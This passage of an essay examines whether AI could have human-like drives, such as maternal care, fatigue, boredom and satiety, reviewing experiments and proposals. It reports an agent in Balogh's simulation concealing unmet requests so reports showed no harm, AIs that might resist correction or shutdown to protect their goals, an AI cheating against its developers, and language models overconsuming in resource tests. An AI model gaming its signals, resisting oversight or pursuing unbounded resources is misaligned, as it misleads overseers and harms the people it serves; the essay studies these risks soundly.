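Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied on LinkedIn that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, "objective-driven AI". The Decoder reports that such a system could act only to achieve the goals people gave it, within built-in guardrails. These would include subservience to humans, empathy and many simple rules such as not running people over. LeCun called these guardrails the AI equivalent of instincts or drives, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn “maternal instincts” are vital*.

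Hinton's and LeCun's proposals are further apart than LeCun suggests. Mothers don't submit to their babies, and Hinton wants an AI that would still be kind when nobody could make it obey. Subservience would also conflict with empathy whenever the stroke patient told her robot to stop the lessons and just do up the buttons. "Don't run people over" is much easier to specify than either. LeCun's empathy guardrail and Hinton's instinct share the difficulty of tying a built-in reward to an abstract concept.

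The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that AI lacks, and that simulated caring guarantees nothing. TechCentral.ie considers this the best criticism of the proposal. Language models do lack progesterone and galanin neurons. But the mouse experiments suggest that these chemicals affect behaviour by changing how certain cells respond to pups, and a program might reproduce that change without the chemicals. Whether the program would feel anything is a separate question. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* also considers a maternal AI implausible, but argues that the missing biochemistry does not fully explain why.

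Thagard's point about guarantees is stronger because it also applies to behaviour. A chatbot may have learned to write warmly about its user's welfare without learning to care about it.

Other critics complain that Hinton didn't explain how to carry out his proposal. He admitted in his Las Vegas talk that he didn't know how to do it technically, according to Entrepreneur. *Why Geoffrey Hinton's AI Fears Need an Engineering Answer* accepts that he offered a hope and not a specification, but argues that nobody can define love precisely enough to train a system on it. An AI would optimise whatever stand-in its developers wrote down, as with the stroke patient's robot. The objection is serious but not decisive, because evolution had no definition of love either and still produced parents who mostly look after their children.

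### An attempt to build it

When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his idea had begun, he answered, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tried it in a very small simulated world. Balogh reversed the roles, arguing that a machine has to learn care as a child before it can be a mother. One network, the mother, supervises another, the child, and then leaves. When a person in this world gets thirsty, the child can bring them water, which earns thanks worth 3 units, or carry on with its own task for a different reward. A person who gets no water within two steps comes to harm.

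One result supports the view that an AI has no such drives unless someone supplies them. If the child's goal and training signals don't depend on what happens to the thirsty person, the child learns exactly the same behaviour no matter which outcomes count as harmful.

Adding care as another reward doesn't work reliably either. Whatever penalty c the designer sets for letting someone go thirsty, the child will still ignore that person once the reward for its own task exceeds 3 + c. Balogh therefore used a veto. The child learns to rate how acceptable each action is for the other person, and may choose only among acceptable actions, whatever reward the rest would bring. This is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to anything in a mammal. The mothers Hrdy describes weighed a baby against food, sleep and their other children, and sometimes decided against the baby.

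To test what happens when the child can tamper with the evidence, Balogh also gave it a new action after training, which concealed unmet requests. A child whose sense of harm came from reports learned to conceal requests on almost every step, and somebody was waiting for water about half the time. It did 22 times as much harm as was unavoidable, while the reports showed none. A child that judged harm by the person's actual condition did no avoidable harm. In this world, at least, attaching care to the person's state was much safer than attaching it to a signal about that state.

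Real people are harder to observe than simulated ones, and the method needs a complete list of situations. When Balogh let two people ask for water at once, the old rules allowed the child to spend a step on its own task, which left it time to serve only one of them.

### Whether the care would last, and how to find out

Balogh's guarantees assume that nobody can alter the veto, so they don't show whether an AI would choose to keep it. Hinton argues that it would, which is a version of Bostrom's point that a system protects its final goals. Hinton now seems less certain. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) cites a report that he asked in Tenerife whether developers could create a protective disposition that would survive in a system that can change its own code.

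If the argument works, it applies to whatever the AI has come to care about. An AI that regarded its successor as its child would defend that attachment as firmly as the mother in Hinton's analogy defends hers, and would be just as unwilling to let engineers correct it. Hinton suggests that other AI mothers might restrain a "rogue mother", but they could do so only if they had become attached to different children from hers.

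Researchers could test much of this before building a powerful AI. They could give a simple brain-like AI a maternal drive and a button that silences crying without helping anyone. If the AI presses the button, it is responding to the crying itself. They could put it in charge of people who are able to learn, and measure how much those people can do unaided a month later. To find out what it treats as its child, they could ask it to divide its time among a person, a copy of itself, a successor in training and a virtual pet, then swap their voices and faces. They could also offer it two changes to its own code, one to make crying less unpleasant and one to change who counts as its child. If Hinton's argument is right, it would refuse the second. It might sensibly accept the first, since many loving parents also seek relief from crying.

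Part of the test is possible with language models today. A company could reward one AI tutor for how grateful its pupils are at the end of each lesson and another for how well its pupils do later without help. If the first tutor's pupils were happier but learned less, that would be evidence that rewarding the signs of care can produce dependence, even in a system with no maternal drive.

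## Fatigue and boredom without a tiring body

Even devoted parents get tired of rocking a baby and bored of reading it the same picture book. Psychologists disagree about whether mental fatigue is a kind of wear. If it is, an AI that looked after someone might get neither tired nor bored, since software doesn't wear out with use.

### Wear in the brain

For years, a popular theory held that self-control uses up a resource, perhaps blood glucose, but several later reviews of the evidence cast doubt on it. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, also point out that vision is one of the brain's heaviest uses of glucose. If glucose were the explanation, recognising faces should be more tiring than doing long sums.

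Fatigue may instead come from something that builds up during work. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control...*, had 40 people do letter tasks for six and a quarter hours. In one task, 24 of them judged whether each letter matched the one three places earlier, while the other 16 compared it only with the one just before. Between blocks, everyone chose between a small reward on easy terms and €50 on less favourable ones, such as a longer wait or half an hour of harder work. A scanner measured chemicals in their brains at three points in the day.

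The group with the hard tasks increasingly chose the small reward, but the group with the easy tasks didn't. By the end of the day, the hard-task group also had more glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, in a frontal region used for demanding mental work. Glutamate levels in the visual cortex didn't differ between the groups. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that too much glutamate outside the cells disrupts signalling and can be toxic, and that the brain limits the build-up by making further effort harder.

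The evidence for this is mixed. Glutamate levels differed between the groups mainly because they fell in the easy group, whereas the theory had predicted a rise in the hard group. The diffusion rate of glutamate and a related chemical did rise in the hard group, as predicted, and people with a larger rise shifted further towards the small rewards (a correlation of 0.43). But both groups reported about the same increase in tiredness over the day. Wiehler and colleagues think choices reveal fatigue better than ratings do, and accept that their results are only correlational.

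### Something better to do

In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) argue that effort is the feeling of an opportunity cost, and that nothing has to run out or build up to produce it. The parts of the mind that handle demanding work can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task means giving up the value of their next-best use. On this account, the feeling of effort prompts people to do something else, and they nearly always have an alternative because they can daydream anywhere. *Feeling the force*, a study of a simulated workday, explains that a hard task has a higher opportunity cost on this account because it leaves less room for daydreaming.

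Otto and Daw (2019), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, tested whether people adjust their mental effort to the value of their time. They gave 32 people twenty minutes to judge as many pairs of squares as they could, picking the square with more dots in each pair. The reward for a correct answer drifted between 5 and 95 cents. People answered faster and made more mistakes when recent rewards had been high, which is when a slow answer forgoes more money by delaying the next one. Two other tasks gave similar results. This is good evidence that people take the value of their time into account, but a twenty-minute task is too short to show much about exhaustion.

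Tired people also tend to do better when someone raises their pay, which suggests that they haven't lost the ability to do the task. Wiehler and colleagues can account for this, since a brain might tolerate more glutamate for a larger reward. They object that a brain which had found something better to do could switch to it without any feeling of exhaustion. They also point to burnout and depression, in which fatigue stops people from doing things they might enjoy. Neither point is decisive, because a feeling may be how the brain makes the switch, and a useful signal can still malfunction.

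Both accounts may be partly right. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2021), 36 people chose 216 times between squeezing a handle for 6 to 10 credits and resting for 1. In a practice round that seldom required any squeezing, they accepted at least 95 per cent of the offers to squeeze. They turned down more and more of these offers as the main task went on. The model that best fit their choices included one kind of fatigue that short rests removed and another that only grew.

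Matthews, Pisauro and colleagues (2023), in *Computational mechanisms underlying the dynamics of physical and cognitive fatigue*, found that fatigue rose and fell with recent effort in 40 people doing mental arithmetic, as it does in physical work such as squeezing a handle. Making mistakes also made them feel more tired. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines energy use, opportunity costs, limits on how much the mind can process at once, and a gradual weakening of the brain's processing units. If this model is right, some causes of fatigue would apply to software and others would not.

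### The value of stopping to think

Kurzban's proposal leaves open what the better use of the mind is and why fatigue grows during a task. As a possible answer, Agrawal and colleagues propose that fatigue signals the value of offline processing, or working through past experience instead of acting. Boredom, they propose, signals the value of exploring, or trying something else in the outside world.

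Their example of offline processing comes from rats. Some cells in the hippocampus fire when a rat is at a particular place in a maze. When the rat stops to rest, the same cells often fire again in order, retracing a route about 25 times faster than the rat could run it. This rarely happens while the rat is running, probably because the cells can represent only one place at a time. A rat therefore has to give up some running time to benefit from replay.

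Agrawal and colleagues calculate whether a pause is worthwhile as follows:

value of pausing = γ^τ × gain × need − (1 − γ^τ) × V

γ is the fraction, between 0 and 1, of a reward's value that remains if it comes one step later, and τ is the length of the pause in steps. The gain is how much better the animal will do each time it returns to the place it has been thinking about. The need is how many times it expects to return, with later visits counting for less. V is the total reward, discounted for delay, that it can expect if it carries on now with its present habits. When the result is positive, thinking is worth more than acting, and Agrawal and colleagues identify this state with fatigue.

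Suppose a courier learning a city wonders whether another turning would be quicker at a certain junction. Working it out would save her 50p a visit, and she expects the equivalent of four more visits. She expects to earn £100 if she keeps driving, and pausing to think would delay both the earnings and the savings, reducing their value by 1 per cent. Pausing is worth 0.99 × £2 − 0.01 × £100, or 98p, so she should stop and think. Once she knows the junction well, more thought might save only 10p a visit. Pausing would then be worth 0.99 × 40p − £1, a loss of about 60p, so she should keep driving.

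A simulated agent in a maze behaved much like this. It replayed nothing on its first run, when it had nothing to learn from. It then replayed a lot, and almost stopped once it knew the route. It replayed less in a smaller maze. This would explain why hard tasks are more tiring than easy ones, and why a task becomes less tiring as someone masters it.

### The value of trying something else

In the simpler formula for boredom, an option's total worth is Q + VOI, where Q is the reward the agent expects from it and VOI, the value of information, is how much trying it would improve later choices. The agent must balance exploiting the best option it knows against exploring others that might be better.

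Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 each round, with equal probability, whether or not anyone plays it. After four rounds it still pays 0 on average, but there is a 5 in 16 chance that it now pays more than 1. A player who checks it gives up 1 on average. Switching only if it has become better gains an average of 7/16 in each later round, so checking is worthwhile if at least three rounds remain after the check. The incentive to check grows because the player becomes less sure what the second machine pays, even though the first still pays the same. Agrawal and colleagues identify this growing incentive with boredom.

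The exact value of information is usually too hard to calculate. A common shortcut is to give each option a bonus of √(2 ln n / nᵢ), where n is the number of choices so far and nᵢ is how often the agent has chosen option i. After 100 choices, an option tried four times gets a bonus of about 1.5, and one tried 90 times gets about 0.3.

### How well the model fits people

Research on interrupted work supports the link between fatigue and offline processing. In an experiment by William Helton and Paul Russell, people who took a break from a monotonous watching task did best when they returned to it, and those who had no break did worst. People who switched to a different task fell in between, and they did better the less it resembled the original. The model predicts this pattern if a similar task occupies the machinery that replay needs. The pattern could also arise if a similar task keeps the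 same brain region working and lets waste build up there.

Andra Geana and colleagues tested the account of boredom by asking people to guess a series of numbers. In one version, the numbers clustered around an average that people could learn. In another, they were completely random, and in a third, the experimenters told people the answers beforehand. People tended to be more bored when they learned less. When they could switch freely between versions, they spent the most time on the one they could learn from, although they would have earned more on the one where they already knew the answers.

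In another of Geana's experiments, people found a task more boring if they expected a more interesting one afterwards, even though they couldn't switch to it early. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) describes a similar result. People sat with only their thoughts in either an empty room or one containing things they weren't allowed to touch, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle. Those in the room with the puzzle were more bored. People seem to get more bored when they are aware of an attractive alternative, whether or not it is available.

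Danckert and Elpidorou doubt that opportunity costs fully explain boredom. Fatigue is supposed to signal such costs too, but it feels different from boredom. Agrawal's model ties the two feelings to different alternatives, which answers this objection, but others are harder to answer. People who are easily bored often fail to do anything about it. People left alone in an empty room have given themselves electric shocks that they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. Family meals can stay enjoyable for decades even though no one learns anything from them. Danckert and Elpidorou think boredom signals that a person's mental engagement has moved outside a comfortable range. They also think meaning matters as well as novelty.

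Nobody has directly tested whether fatigue tracks the value of replay. Agrawal and colleagues suggest disrupting offline processing with magnetic or electrical stimulation and seeing whether people feel more tired. They also mention a result that is awkward for their model, in which a task meant to bore people made them report more fatigue than one meant to require effort. The rating scale may have been at fault, or boredom and fatigue may be less distinct than the model requires.

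### Tired software

If fatigue is wear, most AI systems should never have it. Answering questions doesn't change a language model's weights, and a brain-like AI could learn as the brain does without producing the brain's waste. A brain emulation might be different, because a program detailed enough to reproduce a brain might have to simulate its glutamate too. It would then tire as the original person did, but its operator could instantly reset the simulated glutamate to its morning level, perhaps without affecting the emulation's memories.

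If fatigue is an opportunity cost, it depends on what else the same machinery could do. Suppose the courier is an AI, and a copy on another machine thinks about the junction while the original keeps driving. The original loses no deliveries, so the £1 cost of pausing disappears, and the thinking is worthwhile if its benefit of about £2 exceeds the rent on the second machine. An accurate fatigue signal in the driver should then not fire. But the operator must be able to pass the copy's conclusions back to the driver, which is easy for a better route because it fits in a short message. A surgical AI might still have to do its own offline processing, because a surgeon's skill is probably too complex to pass on this way.

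Thinking speed matters too. If the courier could think a hundred times faster while the traffic moved at the same pace, the pause would cost about a penny instead of £1, so stopping would be worthwhile even to save 10p a visit. By the model's definition, a faster thinker should be "fatigued" more often, though each pause might be too short for anyone to notice.

Restoring a rested state would help in different ways under the two accounts. If fatigue is wear, an operator who restores this morning's save gets back a fresh worker and loses only a day's memories. In Agrawal's model, the worker needed rest to think about those memories, so restoring the save removes the reason to rest by erasing what the worker could have learned from. Shulman's rested copies would do well at short jobs they had already prepared for. But a thousand of them could make the same mistake every day, and none would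 run long enough to work out why.

Designers who copied human fatigue into an AI would probably get something cruder than the formula. Agrawal and colleagues accept that no brain could calculate it exactly, since finding the most valuable thing to think about would take more work than the thinking itself. The brain must rely on rougher cues, which might include recent effort and, judging from the arithmetic experiment, mistakes. In software those cues could be badly wrong. An AI might want to stop after four hours of hard work even though a copy had already done the offline processing for it, and a newly restored copy might feel fresh when it urgently needed to stop and think.

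### Yudkowsky's argument about boredom

Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, argues that an intelligent system's need to explore does not mean it needs boredom. He counts boredom, with sympathy and consciousness, among the few human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value.

He accepts that evolution probably gave people boredom because exploring was useful. But people now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, by contrast, would put a lot of effort at first into finding better ways to make them, then less and less as further research stopped helping. After that it would use the best known method over and over.

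Suppose an AI can play any of ten games. It knows that one of them always gives 7 points. Each of the other nine gives a fixed number of points, equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and the AI learns that number by playing the game once.

With two plays left, the AI should stay with the game it knows, which is worth 7 points a play, and collect 14 points. If it tried a new game first, it would average 5.5 points on that play and 7.6 on the next, when it could choose the better of the two games, for a total of 13.1. With a million plays left, trying a new game still loses an average of 1.5 points on that play, but it adds an average of 0.6 to every later play. The AI should therefore keep trying new games until it finds one worth 10 or has tried them all. Even if it has found a game worth 9, trying another loses an average of only 3.5 points and adds an average of 0.1 to each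 remaining play.

Exploring takes at most nine plays. The AI then plays one game at least 999,991 times, which is right by its own standards. A person would tire of the game long before that, because the thousandth play would be worth less to them than the first.

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who lack human boredom and whose whole civilisation does nothing but play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game anyone has found. They might have non-conscious machines search for a better one. Other aliens might feel a kind of boredom that a slightly different shade of pixel could relieve, and their play would look just as repetitive to humans.

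Human-like boredom also has to ignore some repetition. People don't get bored of breathing, and a scientist shouldn't get bored of changing her mind in response to evidence. Yudkowsky suggests that novelty should matter at the levels between these two. This could be a practical problem for software. He imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it gains access to its own code and sees the same subroutine running each time. A designer would have to specify which repetitions should count, which nobody has to do for the human brain.

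### Tyler's reply

Tim Tyler, one of the essay's readers, answered that boredom is useful to any agent. It mainly stops an agent from trying the same few possibilities repeatedly, which any efficient searcher needs while most possibilities remain unexplored. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker stops exploring only because it has finished searching. Tyler added that human boredom is already partly instrumental, since it varies with the task and people seldom get bored of food or sex. He thought a civilisation should aim for roughly the amount of boredom that is useful, and that Yudkowsky had given no good reason to think doing so would make the future worthless.

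Tyler is right that the ten games are a special case. If there were billions of games and no limit to how good one could be, an AI with a long future might keep looking for a very long time. How soon exploring stops being worthwhile depends on how many good things remain to be found, and Yudkowsky doesn't show that an AI would run out quickly. Changes in the games' values alone wouldn't keep it exploring, though. If they drifted but never rose above 10, an AI getting 10 would have no reason to look elsewhere until its own game got worse.

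But useful exploration need not produce a varied life. The paperclip maker might test new alloys for a billion years without composing a song. A system can also explore by calculation, or by sending out simple probes, while it spends its own time on one activity. Tyler's argument makes it likely that advanced AI would search widely for whatever serves its goals, but it does not resolve most of Yudkowsky's worry, which is about an AI whose goals don't include variety.

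It is less clear that human boredom works as Yudkowsky describes. Another reader pointed out that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years, and suggested that people want new cars and new partners for status. Others mentioned people who never tire of bowling or the racing game Mario Kart. However, Geana's participants gave up money to guess numbers they could learn about, even though knowing the average of those numbers was of no use to them afterwards. A drive to learn fits that result better than a calculation of what learning would earn them.

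### Whether a copy's experience counts

Suppose ten copies of the AI can share results. Nine each try a different new game once, and from the second round all ten play the best one. Sharing has removed the uncertainty that made exploring worthwhile, so a signal that tracked the value of information should register a game as explored as soon as any copy reports on it. A copy might then have good reason never to try nine of the ten games.

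A woman can read fifty reviews of a restaurant and still look forward to her first meal there, but she may be tired of its menu after eating there every day for a month. If her boredom depends on repetition in her own memory, an emulation of her should find a symphony fresh the first time she hears it, even if a thousand other copies have already heard it. If an operator gave the emulation those copies' memories, the symphony might seem stale before she had heard it herself.

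Such a drive would not prevent repetition across a lineage. A million copies could each hear the same symphony for the first time, and none of them would be bored. A single emulation could also repeat its best day without boredom by restoring itself every night from a save made before that day. Boredom would fail completely at its function, which is to make an animal explore, because the cue of repetition would never occur. Only a learned concept, such as the wish for a varied life, could give the emulation a reason to object. To prevent this, designers would need a record of experience that restoring a save couldn't erase, and they would have to decide how much the experiences of other copies should count.

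### What would settle these disputes

An emulation would allow a test of fatigue that isn't possible in a living brain. After the emulation had done a hard day's work, its operator could change its simulated chemistry or update its memories with what it would have learned from offline processing, each without affecting the other.

| Change after a day's work | If fatigue is wear | If it signals the value of offline processing | If it follows rough cues such as recent effort |
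|---|---|---|---|
| Reset glutamate, keep the day's memories | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| Add lessons that a copy worked out, keep glutamate as it is | Stays | Goes | Stays |

Until emulations exist, the best evidence would come from experiments that alter glutamate or interrupt replay in people, then measure both how tired they feel and what they choose. Measuring only one would not resolve the puzzle in Wiehler's results, where people's choices did not match how tired they felt.

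To study boredom, researchers could train agents on very long tasks without rewarding novelty. Some agents would have a small, fixed set of activities, and others would have a world where they could always find something better. Both Yudkowsky and Tyler would expect the agents with few activities to settle on one. Yudkowsky would have the stronger case if the others also settled into a narrow routine, and Tyler would if they kept finding new kinds of activity. Language models wouldn't be suitable, because one that avoids tedious work may have learned to do so from human writing.

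Another group of agents could have a drive modelled on human boredom. Researchers would offer them an activity that was more rewarding than any other but had nothing left to teach them, and see whether they eventually gave it up. The researchers would then let the agents erase their memories of the activity. If the agents did this to enjoy it as new again, even human boredom wouldn't prevent the future that Yudkowsky fears.

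## Satiety and drives that stop when satisfied

Satiety makes a person stop eating when their body has had enough, and they start again when it runs short. It differs from boredom, which makes a person stop playing a game because they have played it too often. Satiety works as a control process with three parts: a variable, such as the amount of water in the body; a set point, which is the level the drive serves to maintain; and a reward that shrinks as the variable approaches the set point. An AI could have such a drive without a body, since the variable could be a battery's charge or a number of restored films. But copying the AI or restoring it from a saved state can change how much it takes to satisfy the drive.

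### Reward as a shrinking gap

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define a drive as the distance between an animal's present state and its set point. Anything that reduces the drive is rewarding, by the amount of the reduction. In a simple version, the drive is the square of the gap:

D = (set point − level)²

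reward = D before − D after

Suppose the set point is 100 and the level is 80, so the drive is 400. The agent takes in 10 units at a time. The last column shows what a different agent would earn at a fixed rate of 10 points a unit.

| Step | Level afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward for closing the gap | Reward at a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
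| 3 | 110 | 100 | −100 | 100 |

The agent with a set point learns to stop at 100 because going further reduces its reward, while the agent rewarded at a fixed rate never has a reason to stop.

The general formula is D = (Σ|gap|ⁿ)^(1/m), where the sum covers all the body's needs. The squared version sets n to 2 and m to 1. Keramati and Gutkin prefer n > m > 1, because a severe need then makes it less rewarding to satisfy the others. Hungry animals, for example, lose interest in sex.

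The theory also requires the agent to be somewhat impatient. An agent that let its level fall from 80 to 0 before raising it to 100 would lose 9,600 in reward and then gain 10,000, for a total of 400, the same as if it had gone straight to 100. If it valued future rewards as much as present ones, it would therefore be indifferent between a steady life and near-starvation. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an agent discounts future rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimizes its discounted deviations from the set point. A designer who made an ageless AI perfectly patient might unintentionally remove its reason to keep anything steady.

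Desire and satiety depend on partly different signals. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water, but ignored a new key that sent water directly into their stomachs. Yet it took the same amount of water to satisfy them by either route. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how much food or drink will help, and that saccharin is attractive because it makes the estimate too high. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same theory to the appetite for salt. An emulation would need working versions of both signals. If it could taste simulated food but its simulated blood sugar never rose, it might never stop eating.

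### Why an AI that can have enough might be safer

Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues that AI safety tests neglect goals that can be satisfied, and introduces a set of simulated worlds to test for them. If Yudkowsky's paperclip maker wanted exactly 100 paperclips, it would fail at its own goal by making more. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, stress that too much of a bounded good harms the goal the agent was pursuing, in addition to any side effects.

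One proposal for goals with no natural limit, such as money, is to use diminishing returns. In one test, reward grows with the logarithm of the total, so going from 100 to 110 units earns about 9.6 points and going from 1,000 to 1,010 earns 1 point. This makes an agent less eager but never gives it a reason to stop.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* observes that almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. An AI might similarly cheat to get something its developers could easily have given it, such as a high score. Redwood Research proposes giving an AI such things for as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers. To find out how much is enough, developers would let the AI choose between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99 per cent chance of whatever easily provided thing it wants most. If the AI is indifferent, the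 payment is large enough that rebellion would do little more to satisfy its easily met wants.

An informal trial had little success with Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having such preferences, though in one sample it chose a donation to charity. Redwood Research acknowledges that the proposal also has risks. A satisfied AI might get lazy, and training it to work hard anyway might make it harder to satisfy. If it also had more ambitious and dangerous goals, satisfying the harmless ones could leave it free to concentrate on the dangerous ones.

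### Whether language models stop at enough

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in 10 runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the model saw the current numbers, its latest rewards and the full history, and replied with how much to consume. In the simplest task, the model had to keep one level near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The model could raise the level by consuming, but had to wait for it to fall. Each unit consumed earned a point. If the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference.

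Both models mostly succeeded at this. But when they had two independent levels to maintain, they often started well and then let one rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets for about 40 steps, then kept raising one of them and finished 227 above the target. In another, it finished 10,978 above, and towards the end it was often consuming more than 300 units a step, which gained it about 300 points and lost it about 100,000.

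The other tasks also went badly. When the models harvested potatoes that regrew faster if more were left in the ground, Claude took too many and GPT-4o mini took too few, at times repeating the cycle 2, 3, 4. When the models divided ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, both tended to put everything into one goal. Saying in the prompt that balance was beneficial helped, but didn't prevent every failure. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models that went wrong usually didn't recover.

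The cause is unclear. In the worst run, the amounts GPT-4o mini consumed rose in steps of five from 15 to 325, with a few interruptions. That looks more like a model continuing a number sequence than a growing appetite. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this kind of self-imitation as one possible explanation. They also suggest that training may have taught the models to maximise whatever they are given, or that long repetition pushes a model into a state resembling human stress or boredom.

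Consumption always earned a point in these tests, even at the target, so the models had a small unlimited reward as well as a set point. The penalties were much larger, so this reward can't justify what the models did, but it may have contributed to it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each failure occurred. Both models were small and are now old, and the February 2026 version of the paper doesn't add newer ones.

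*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a test in which models requested resources from a shared pool. With no limit on requests, GPT-4.1 Mini's average overclaim ratio, which measures how far requests exceed need, was 0.64. A visible limit reduced this to 0.07, and adding an instruction to request only what it needed reduced it to zero. But episodes across the study averaged about two model calls, so it couldn't have detected a drift that took 40 steps to appear.

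### Machines with needs of their own

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, want set points in machines for almost the opposite reason to Pihlakas, who hopes for an AI that is content to stop. They think an intelligent agent should have its own goal of self-preservation, as living things do, which would mean it always had something at stake. They propose using soft robotics to build machines that regulate their own internal condition, and might therefore have an equivalent of feelings and care about what they do.

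Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried a version of this in software in *Need is All You Need*. Their network classified images such as handwritten digits, and the images it processed could raise or lower its learning rate. It adapted better than a network without this feature when the correct labels changed over time, especially when they changed quickly. This supports the claim that needs can make a machine more adaptable, but it isn't evidence that the network felt anything.

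Mind Matters (2020), a website that is often sceptical about AI, calls such hopes a mixture of hype and denial, and complains of confusion about what is being discussed. The complaint is partly fair, since a thermostat also regulates a variable and nobody thinks it has feelings. Hossaini's warning about AI that maintains itself like a living organism matters more for safety. An AI with a set point of 100 restored films can stop when it reaches that number. If it also has a set point for its own survival, it may resist being switched off however many films it has restored.

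### A thousand appetites or one

Suppose an AI has a set point of 100 units of computing credit and currently has 80. Its operator makes a thousand copies. If each copy has its own counter, each seeks another 20 units, so the copies together seek 20,000. A designer who had tested only the original would badly underestimate this total, even though each copy is as moderate as the original. The drive also doesn't discourage further copying, because starting another copy doesn't change the existing counters.

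If the thousand copies share one counter, they need 20 units in total. But the counter would have to update quickly. If every copy read 80 at the same moment and fetched 20 units, the total would reach 20,080.

A shared counter also works only for things a lineage can hold in common, such as money. Suppose the counter recorded the average battery charge of a thousand robots, with 999 at 100 and one at zero. If drive is the squared shortfall from 100, the average of 99.9 would produce a drive of only 0.01, although one robot was about to shut down. Adding up the robots' separate drives would give 10,000, all of it from the empty battery, so the whole lineage would have a strong reason to help.

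Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested something close to this with two simple simulated agents, only one of which could reach food. That agent could eat the food or pass it to its partner. When its reward depended only on its own energy, it didn't learn to share, even when it could see that its partner was hungry. When the researchers added half of its partner's drive to its own, it learned to feed its partner.

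In another of their simulations, both agents could move around and find food, and either could become too weak to move until the other fed it. One network controlled both agents and learned from both agents' experience, so they were in effect copies. They still learned to help each other only when the researchers coupled their drives. These agents are far simpler than anything with human drives, but the result suggests that identical code isn't enough to make one copy's hunger matter to another.

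Restarting an AI from an earlier save can also bring back a drive it had already satisfied. Suppose an AI with a set point of 100 restored films is saved after finishing 80. It finishes the other 20, and its operator then restarts it from the save. If it counts the films in the archive, it will find 100 and stop. If it relies on its saved counter, it will produce 20 more than anyone wanted, and will do so again after every restart from that save.

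An employer might do this on purpose. In Shulman's account, operators save a worker at its most productive moment, which for a worker with a set point may be when it is still below that point. In the worked example, the step from 80 to 90 earns 300 and the next earns only 100. The employer could keep the worker eager indefinitely by restarting it from 80 after every step, so that it is never satisfied.

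The AI might also learn to reset the counter while keeping its memories. An animal that has eaten has to get hungry before it can enjoy another full meal, and in the example getting hungry subtracts the same 400 points that refilling adds. An AI that could set its counter back to 80 without registering the loss would gain 400 points each time it refilled, making it as insatiable as an agent rewarded for each unit.

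### Why a satisfied AI might keep going

*Can the AI be satisfied*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that even an AI with a very limited goal could find uses for endless resources. An AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could keep using resources to become more certain that the car was red, and to build defences against anyone ever painting it blue.

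How long an AI keeps checking that its drive is satisfied depends on the penalty for effort. Suppose its counter reads 100, but it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the true level is 80. Its expected drive is 1 per cent of 400 (the gap of 20, squared), or 4. If each round of checking cuts the chance of error to a tenth of what it was, the first round is worth 3.6, the second 0.36 and the third 0.036. With an effort penalty of 0.1 per round, the AI will stop after two rounds. If the same error would last for a million steps and the AI cares equally about all of them, it will stop after eight rounds, and if there is no penalty for effort, it will never stop.

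Much of the restraint that people attribute to satiety may therefore come from laziness, which an AI could get around by copying itself. A critic of homeostatic goals has imagined an AI that wants 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every action slightly unpleasant. It could rent a server and start a copy of itself without the unpleasantness, which would then guard the bin tirelessly. A defender could reply that a well-designed AI would have many needs and would consider any damage its copy did to them, but this would help only if those needs happened to cover whatever the copy might damage.

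If Anyone Builds It also points out that one insatiable want makes the whole agent insatiable. People with enough oxygen don't stockpile more, but most would accept an easy chance to become much richer, and it describes the wish for acclaim as harder to satisfy too. It gives no data for this, though the contrast is familiar. A brain-like AI has little use for hunger or thirst, and Byrnes most wants to give it sympathy and the wish for approval. Designers who followed this advice might leave out the human drives that reliably stop and keep some that don't. Copies could make this worse, because if a thousand copies each wanted to be the most admired, at least 999 would always be dissatisfied.

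### How to find out whether satiety carries over

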